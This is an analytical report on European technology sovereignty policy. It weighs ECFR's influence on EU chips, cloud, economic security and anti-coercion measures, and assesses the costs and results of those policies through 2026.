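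Citing urgency, the Commission proposed the Chips Act without the impact assessment that normally accompanies a major proposal, and its staff published their supporting analysis three months later. This left outsiders few chances to influence the drafting, and ECFR had far fewer than it had with the ACI. The chip shortage, American competition, Breton and the large member states are enough to explain the law. ECFR probably contributed only to the general mood in which governments discussed it.

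### The economic security strategy and doctrine

The EU took the idea of "economic security" largely from abroad. Japan passed an Economic Security Promotion Act in 2022, and the United States was tightening its controls on technology exports. According to Bruegel, the EU's June 2023 economic security strategy was part of a coordinated transatlantic response to China, whose dominance in processing critical raw materials was a particular worry. The G7 was the main forum for this coordination.

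Von der Leyen had announced the strategy on 30 March 2023, in a speech on China that made "de-risking" the EU's watchword. She wanted to reduce dangerous dependencies without cutting economic ties. Two of ECFR's competitors, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and the European Policy Centre in Brussels, hosted the speech. This does not show that they wrote it or gave her the idea. But ECFR's access to Weyand and Dombrovskis through its events counts in its favour on the ACI, so the hosts' access to von der Leyen should count in theirs here.

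ECFR's main author on the subject is Tobias Gehrke. In May 2023 he and Julian Ringhof published *The power of control*, which called for a more strategic European approach to restricting technology exports. The EU's economic security strategy came out a month later and listed technology leakage as one of four risks. The paper was well timed to inform the details, but von der Leyen had already promised the strategy and had discussed sensitive technology in her March speech. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022 and then pressed the Dutch government to do the same, so any official working on economic security in early 2023 was already dealing with export controls.

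ECFR has a longer record on economic security. Its 2019 report proposed adding "an economic security element" to the Commission's work on foreign policy, four years before the strategy. But in 2017 Juncker's Commission had already proposed screening foreign investment for security risks, which rests on the same reasoning.

The strategy's vagueness also makes it hard to trace to anyone. Bruegel complains that the Commission did not define economic security clearly and used it as an umbrella term for a collection of instruments. Nearly every institute that had written about trade, technology or China could therefore find some of its own ideas in the strategy.

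The economic security doctrine of December 2025 shows that a resemblance between a think tank's advice and EU policy is weak evidence of influence. On 2 December, the day before the Commission adopted the doctrine, Bruegel published a brief calling on the EU to move from assessing risks to using its economic tools coherently. The doctrine sets out how to use those tools together, but the brief came too late to be the cause. Both probably followed the same public instruction from von der Leyen, who in September 2024 had asked Maroš Šefčovič, the incoming trade commissioner, for a doctrine on "the strategic use of our economic security tools". If Bruegel had published six months earlier, the same resemblance might have looked like influence.

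The 2023 strategy assumed that Washington would help. By 2025, China was restricting exports of raw materials and Trump had threatened the EU with tariffs, so the EU had to plan for American coercion as well. Former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi had covered economic security in major reports to the EU in 2024. Letta suggested an Economic Security Council, which is closer to ECFR's earlier idea for a sovereignty committee than anything the Commission had adopted.

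Gehrke's most relevant contribution, *Brussels hold'em* (March 2025), set out the economic "cards" the EU could play against Trump. The idea that Europe should know where others depend on it goes back at least to ECFR's 2019 work, and Bruegel made the same recommendation in December 2025. ECFR may well have helped make the idea familiar. Showing that the idea entered the doctrine through ECFR would require evidence from the drafters, such as the citations that exist for the ACI.

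### The technology sovereignty package

Late in 2025, about six months before the Commission's technology sovereignty package, ECFR published Giorgos Verdi's *Get over your X*, a plan for reducing dependence on American technology. Verdi imagines Trump giving himself the power to cut foreign users off from American cloud, AI and military software. He argues that the EU should prepare by building its own "stack", the layers of technology that depend on one another, as AI depends on cloud computing and cloud computing on chips.

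In the brief, Verdi picks only four layers for Europe to build up: space, chips, cloud and AI. In these, Europe is weak, the military stakes are high and a foreign government could most easily use the dependence as a threat. The brief leaves out telecoms networks because Nokia and Ericsson already make the equipment. Within each layer, Verdi wants the EU to build "just enough" capability to escape the threat. Public administration and defence would come first, while tourism or agriculture could go on using American services.

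The package shares the brief's purpose, and both deal with problems ECFR had been writing about for years. But much of what Verdi recommended was already under way or came from someone else.

- **The stack.** The EuroStack idea was about two years old by ECFR's own reckoning and had circulated mainly among civil society groups and competition specialists. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, and Francesca Bria, who had run digital policy for the city of Barcelona, were among its leading advocates. Bria and two co-authors published a full report on it for a German foundation, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, in February 2025.
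- **A second Chips Act.** All 27 governments had called for one in a declaration in September 2025, which Verdi cites.
- **Cloud rules.** The Commission was already preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act, and Verdi proposed provisions for it. In November 2025 it had also begun to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter "gatekeeper" rules of the Digital Markets Act, another of the brief's recommendations.
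- **Preference for European suppliers.** Verdi credits Draghi with the idea of minimum quotas in public purchasing.

A law on chips or cloud computing in the package is therefore weak evidence of ECFR's influence. The adoption of its more specific proposals would be stronger evidence. Verdi proposed that the EU raise its share of the world's AI computing power to 5 per cent and later 10 per cent, found a European Chip Design Academy, concentrate new chip production on the older types that carmakers and industry mostly use, and direct a major share of public AI investment to open-source models. ECFR was not alone in making even the last two proposals. The EU's auditors had already criticised the first Chips Act for neglecting ordinary chips.

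ECFR's strongest reply is that Verdi offered cautious governments a smaller version of the EuroStack, with its parts in order of priority. By late 2025 the full plan had a reputation for being enormous and unaffordable. The smaller version could matter in the negotiations between the Parliament and the member states, the stage at which the ACI moved closest to ECFR's advice.

### Who influences whom

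Sceptics can go further and argue that governments influence ECFR more than it influences them. Foreign ministries helped with the 2019 report, and officials sat on the task force that discussed coercion. Verdi spoke to national officials in July 2025 about their worries that reserving cloud contracts for European companies would break trade rules, so governments were debating that idea months before the brief recommended it. A think tank that consults this widely will tend to publish views that at least some officials already hold.

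Funders may have a similar effect. Luminate, which paid for Verdi's brief, is a foundation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. It campaigns against the power of large technology companies and would not have expected a paper praising American cloud providers. Foundations rarely need to dictate conclusions, because they can choose authors whose views they know. As a result, only some arguments get money, staff and a launch event.

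ECFR has often told officials things they did not want to hear. It criticised "strategic autonomy" although the French government, the term's main champion, is a donor. The EU never took up ECFR's proposal for a sovereignty committee and rejected its proposal for a Resilience Office. These episodes suggest that ECFR does more than repeat its sponsors' views, but they also weaken the case for its influence, since its most distinctive proposals are largely the ones that failed. Where policy did follow ECFR's advice, several others had usually given the same advice.

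ECFR's defenders could accept all of this and still claim that ECFR mattered. Ideas about sovereignty were common in Paris in 2017, but they worried governments in Berlin, Warsaw and The Hague, which feared protectionism or a break with Washington. ECFR surveyed how each capital understood the idea, explained why many found it anti-American, and recast it as a way to bargain within an interdependent world. If that made a French idea easier for others to accept, ECFR had influence even though it invented little of the idea. Blockmans's complaint about Brussels events with more "tanking" than thinking would then overlook part of the events' purpose, since a reception can help an official from a doubtful government get used to an idea.

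This is plausible, but the change of heart has other explanations. *The EU's Geoeconomic Turn* points out that Brexit removed the leading free-trade government from the EU, that elections brought more interventionist parties to power, and that German industry dropped much of its resistance as Chinese competition grew. The federation of German industry published its call for a tougher approach to China in January 2019, five months before ECFR's report on strategic sovereignty. ECFR's persuasion would have mattered most in Germany, where the largest companies had already begun to change their position.

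## Is technology sovereignty the right aim, and has it worked?

Most people in this debate think it matters who supplies Europe's technology, but almost nobody wants Europe to make all of it. They disagree about what European alternatives would cost, how likely Washington is to cut off services, and whether Europe can use the economic power it already has. So far, the EU is well behind its target on chips, European cloud companies have lost market share, and analysts dispute whether the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) has deterred anyone.

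### The critics and the advocates

Bauer and Erixon (2020) make the free-trade case in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, a paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. They argue that most of the economic benefit of a new technology goes to the places that adopt it, so Europeans should use the best available, wherever it comes from. In their view, if governments subsidise European copies of existing services, taxpayers will pay for inferior products. Smaller, open economies would lose most, because they would give up foreign technology for the sake of French and German industry. Bauer and Erixon would rather the EU remove the remaining barriers within its single market and write technology rules with the United States and other allies.

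Bauer and Erixon also cite a forecast that the EU's share of world output will fall to about 9 per cent by 2050, and conclude that Europe cannot become less dependent on the rest of the world while its share shrinks. This is a good argument against self-sufficiency, but a small economy can still control something that others need, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the leading maker of chip production equipment. Bauer and Erixon are also closer to ECFR's position than their title suggests, since they quote with approval its 2019 statement that there is "no such thing as technological independence" in an open economy.

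The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large American technology companies, supported the study. Its members would lose sales under the policies the study criticises, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. Luminate's funding of ECFR's work on the other side is a reason to check that work carefully too.

Others accept the aim but want to pursue it in cooperation with Washington. *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (Blockmans 2026), a paper for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, calls for "selective technological sovereignty". The EU would reduce its critical dependencies while working with the United States on AI safety, chip supply chains, cybersecurity and research. Blockmans thinks that the EU has considerable leverage but that using it could raise costs for European businesses and provoke retaliation.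 Selective sovereignty should suit the governments that told ECFR in its 2019 survey that "strategic autonomy" sounded anti-American. But it depends on an American government willing to cooperate on terms that Europeans can accept.

A third group finds the EU too timid. Giorgos Verdi wrote ECFR's plan for reducing dependence on American technology. By July 2026 he had become policy lead at Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, so his criticism of the June 2026 package is not ECFR's. In *Crackdown on US Big Tech key to European tech sovereignty* (2026), he argues that the Commission's plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity would mostly enrich the American companies that dominate the market. He wants the EU to enforce its competition rules against these companies and stop them from buying promising European firms. In May 2026, the Dutch government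 similarly blocked the American company Kyndryl from taking over Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider.

EuroStack's backers also found the package too cautious, as William Echikson reports for CEPA, an American think tank. Other European critics wanted explicit "Buy European" clauses and larger subsidies for AI. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted the Commission to say more clearly that the European public sector can no longer trust the United States.

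ECFR's reply to the charge of protectionism is that European providers would compete alongside American ones, with only the most sensitive government work reserved for European providers. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on public purchasing allow exceptions for purchases that are "indispensable for national security". This is a reasonable argument for reserving a defence ministry's cloud contract. It is much less convincing for the plan's quotas for European products in public purchasing more generally, which are meant to help an infant industry grow. Governments in the EU buy about €2.5 trillion of goods and services a year, and most of that has little to do with national security.

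### Cost, and the results on chips and cloud

Estimates of the cost vary widely because they cover different policies. Echikson cites several that put the cost of replacing all non-European technology at between €3 trillion and €5 trillion, though hardly anyone proposes doing that. Francesca Bria and her co-authors, who favour the EuroStack, estimated its cost at about €300 billion over ten years. ECFR's more limited aim of having "just enough" technology would still be expensive. For space alone, it wanted European public funding to rise to €60 billion, from less than €12 billion in 2023.

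The first Chips Act is the best test so far of what public money can do. Its target was for the EU to have 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported a Commission forecast that the share would reach only 11.7 per cent by then. (ECFR gives the forecast as 11.3 per cent.) The auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target, because it would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity to do so.

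The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the €86 billion that the Act was supposed to mobilise, with the rest to come from national governments and companies. The world's largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023 alone. The auditors warned that so much of the money was going to a few large projects that the failure of one would matter. Three months later, Intel cancelled the factory it had planned to build in Magdeburg, Germany, for about €30 billion.

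The record of the Chips Act fits both the free traders' view that it is another failed industrial policy and ECFR's view that it is a sensible policy with too little money. Market share is also a poor measure of security. Because the Act neglected older types of chip, the EU could get closer to 20 per cent of the market and still run short of the chips its carmakers need. More factories would not make up for Europe's weakness in design, where its companies do only about 1 per cent of the world's work.

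The cloud figures are worse. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2025, according to ECFR. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have about 70 per cent between them, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have about 2 per cent each. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the market, found that the European share stopped falling in 2022. European providers' cloud sales had grown quickly since 2017, but the whole market had grown faster.

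Customers had good reasons to choose the American companies, which offer storage, email, AI tools and other services in one place. Bauer and Erixon would not interfere with that choice. ECFR objects that customers are not entirely free to choose, because providers tie their services together and charge customers to move their data elsewhere. Both explanations are probably right, but they support different remedies. Banning exit fees would make switching easier without favouring any company, whereas purchase quotas would favour European companies even if customers still preferred the American ones.

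European providers lost half their market share while EU leaders spoke often about digital sovereignty. This suggests that speeches and strategies had little effect on what people bought. It is not evidence that preference for European suppliers fails, because the EU had not tried it on any scale.

In AI, ECFR expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centres together to provide only about 2 per cent of the world's computing power by 2027. Governments have since agreed to found a European Future AI Lab with companies, which will work on frontier models. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion. That is a small budget for a lab meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese models.

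### Would Washington cut Europe off?

The case for paying these costs depends heavily on whether the United States would ever use Europe's dependence against it. Advocates most often cite the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor lost access to American digital services after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Echikson writes that Microsoft gave in to pressure and blocked the emails of members of the court, although Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court as a whole. The court later replaced Microsoft with openDesk, a European open-source alternative.

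ECFR also notes that American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network while negotiating over the country's minerals. It adds that in January 2025 Joe Biden's outgoing administration limited how many advanced AI chips some EU countries could buy. The administration was trying to stop the chips from reaching China and had no quarrel with those countries. Trump's administration dropped the rule, but the episode supports ECFR's argument that a change of president would not remove the risk.

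None of these cases comes close to a general shutdown. One affected people under sanctions, one was a threat that Washington did not carry out, and one was a limit on future sales. American companies would also lose one of their largest markets in a general shutdown. To reassure customers, Microsoft has promised to go to court if Washington orders it to stop its European cloud services, and Amazon has announced a "European Sovereign Cloud" under local control. ECFR answers that these companies must ultimately obey American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets American authorities demand data that the companies store abroad.

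Selective pressure on an institution or a small group of officials is therefore the more realistic danger. It is a better reason to provide alternatives for courts, ministries and armed forces than to build a European replacement for every service. Bauer and Erixon pointed out in 2020 that foreign cloud services had kept working during the pandemic while several European governments' own systems had failed. That is good evidence that the foreign services were technically reliable, but no foreign government was trying to interrupt them at the time.

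ECFR itself warns that American export controls can apply to foreign companies whose products contain American components. A European cloud running on Nvidia's chips would therefore remain exposed to those controls. It would still be safer than an American service, because installed chips keep working while a provider can close an account overnight, but Washington could stop the cloud from expanding by blocking sales of more chips.

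### The unused Anti-Coercion Instrument

If Europe could credibly threaten to retaliate, it would have less need to replace American technology. The Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) was supposed to make that threat credible, but the EU had not used it by July 2026.

Its slow procedure is partly responsible. The Commission can take four months to examine a case, and the Council another eight to ten weeks to vote. The Commission must also consult businesses and consumers before it imposes any measures. The EU can shorten these periods, but an American president can impose a tariff within days.

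The larger obstacle is political. According to the German Marshall Fund, the EU almost activated the ACI after Trump imposed steep tariffs on European goods in April 2025. The two sides instead settled the dispute four months later in the Turnberry agreement. In *The EU's geoeconomic gap*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), Kristeri and Buchanan Ponczek (2026) write that the tariffs seemed to be "a textbook case" for the instrument. They think governments held back because they feared a wider trade war that would cost some member states more than others. The EU had also presented the ACI as strictly defensive, so governments had to justify its use on legal and ethical grounds.

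The EU had another chance to use the ACI in January 2026, when Trump, who wanted to annex the Danish territory of Greenland, threatened additional tariffs of 10 per cent on goods from eight European countries. Several European politicians called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January. EU leaders met the next day and reportedly told the Commission to speed up its preparations for using the ACI.

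In *Europe's Trade Power and the Race Against Deindustrialization*, a brief for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, Rühlig (2026) takes this as evidence that Trump "responds to pressure". He notes that Trump also backed down when China retaliated against American tariffs. Kristeri and Buchanan Ponczek are more sceptical. They argue that an instrument the EU cannot activate is hardly a credible deterrent, although the Commission says the ACI deters others simply by existing.

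The two papers differ mainly because Rühlig emphasises the Greenland threat, which Trump withdrew, while the FIIA paper emphasises the 2025 tariffs, which he imposed although the ACI was already law. The Greenland episode is weak evidence for deterrence, because Trump had other reasons to retreat. He had just discussed Greenland with NATO's secretary general, and American share prices had fallen sharply the day before. The leaders' instruction to the Commission came too late to influence him, although earlier talk of the ACI may have done so. The tariffs are clearer evidence that the ACI did not deter him in 2025. It may work better when a threat concerns a member's territory, since governments find it easier to unite over that than over tariff rates.

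According to both papers, the EU already has enough instruments. The FIIA paper recommends modest changes, such as sharing more information among governments and clarifying when the EU can use each tool. Rühlig wants to reverse the voting rule, so that the Commission could act unless a qualified majority objected. Suppose 15 governments representing 60 per cent of the EU's population want to declare that coercion has occurred. They would fail under the current rule, which requires 65 per cent, but succeed under Rühlig's, because the 12 opponents would fall well short of a qualified majority.

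This would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to give up a power they insisted on when they negotiated the law. Rühlig also proposes that the EU compensate companies hurt by foreign retaliation, which might make exposed governments less afraid to act. ECFR suggested something similar in 2021.

### ECFR's own doubts

ECFR has acknowledged that Europe has gained little sovereignty. Its 2022 European Sovereignty Index scored member states' capabilities and commitment in six fields, and technology was among the weakest. A year later, Jana Puglierin and Jeremy Shapiro, a co-author of the original case for strategic sovereignty, argued in *The art of vassalisation* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Europeans more dependent on the United States, after years of promises to become less so.

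Shapiro and Puglierin blamed a long shift in relative power as well as the war. In 2008 the EU's economy was slightly larger than America's, at $16.2 trillion against $14.7 trillion. By 2022 the American economy had grown to $25 trillion, while the EU and Britain together had reached only $19.8 trillion. Exchange rates account for part of the change. The United States had also extended its lead in technology and military strength. Europeans could not agree on the purpose of greater sovereignty or on who should lead them towards it.

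Their diagnosis partly supports Bauer and Erixon, who also worried about Europe's declining weight and thought faster growth would do more for its independence than protection would. It also helps explain why the ACI stayed unused. Verdi's brief for ECFR names military dependence as one reason the EU did not retaliate against Trump's tariffs in 2025. If that is right, a European cloud or a new voting rule would not remove the main source of American leverage, because governments that rely on American troops and weapons would still hesitate to start a trade fight.

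### The 2026 package in the Council and Parliament

The European Commission's June 2026 package contains two draft laws, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* and the *Chips Act 2.0*, which would replace the first Chips Act. The cloud proposal, which has caused more argument, would sort public bodies' cloud services into four "assurance levels", with stricter conditions for more sensitive work.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the Commission was excluding trusted companies because of where they are headquartered. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, concluded almost the opposite, that the law would probably "preserve the status quo". These complaints are compatible because they concern different levels of the proposal. Level three generally excludes providers under foreign control, as the association fears.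 But by Warso and Irion's account, about 70 per cent of public sector activities would fall into level one, and even level two would leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving American companies. The proposal also leaves hardware out of its assessment of sovereignty, so it would not address dependence on Nvidia's chips.

Some of the companies the law is supposed to help are also unhappy with it. Lauwereys (2026), in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned that most independent providers could not meet the conditions for sovereignty. The Commission replied that sovereignty depends on whether the technology in a service was designed, developed and manufactured in Europe, not on the provider's nationality. A European company that resells American software could therefore fail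 to qualify.

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. A European Parliamentary Research Service briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), still listed that proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November. Echikson thinks that governments might weaken the package, but expects Parliament to toughen it. A large cross-party majority in Parliament had called for an ambitious cloud law before the Commission made its proposal, according to heise online's *Digital liberation*. In November, members were still arguing that the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews's *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

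Governments are harder to predict. A few years ago most of them rejected a French-led attempt to impose sovereignty requirements on cloud contracts, and Echikson links their change of attitude to the International Criminal Court case. All 27 had asked for a second chips law, but progress since June has been mostly procedural. In July the Council asked for the opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body (Council of the EU, *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council*, 2026).

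Some of the most contentious questions may be settled in other laws. On 3 December industry ministers debated a public procurement act and the Industrial Accelerator Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The Industrial Accelerator Act contains "Buy European" provisions for strategic industries. ECFR had named procurement reform as one way to introduce its purchase quotas.
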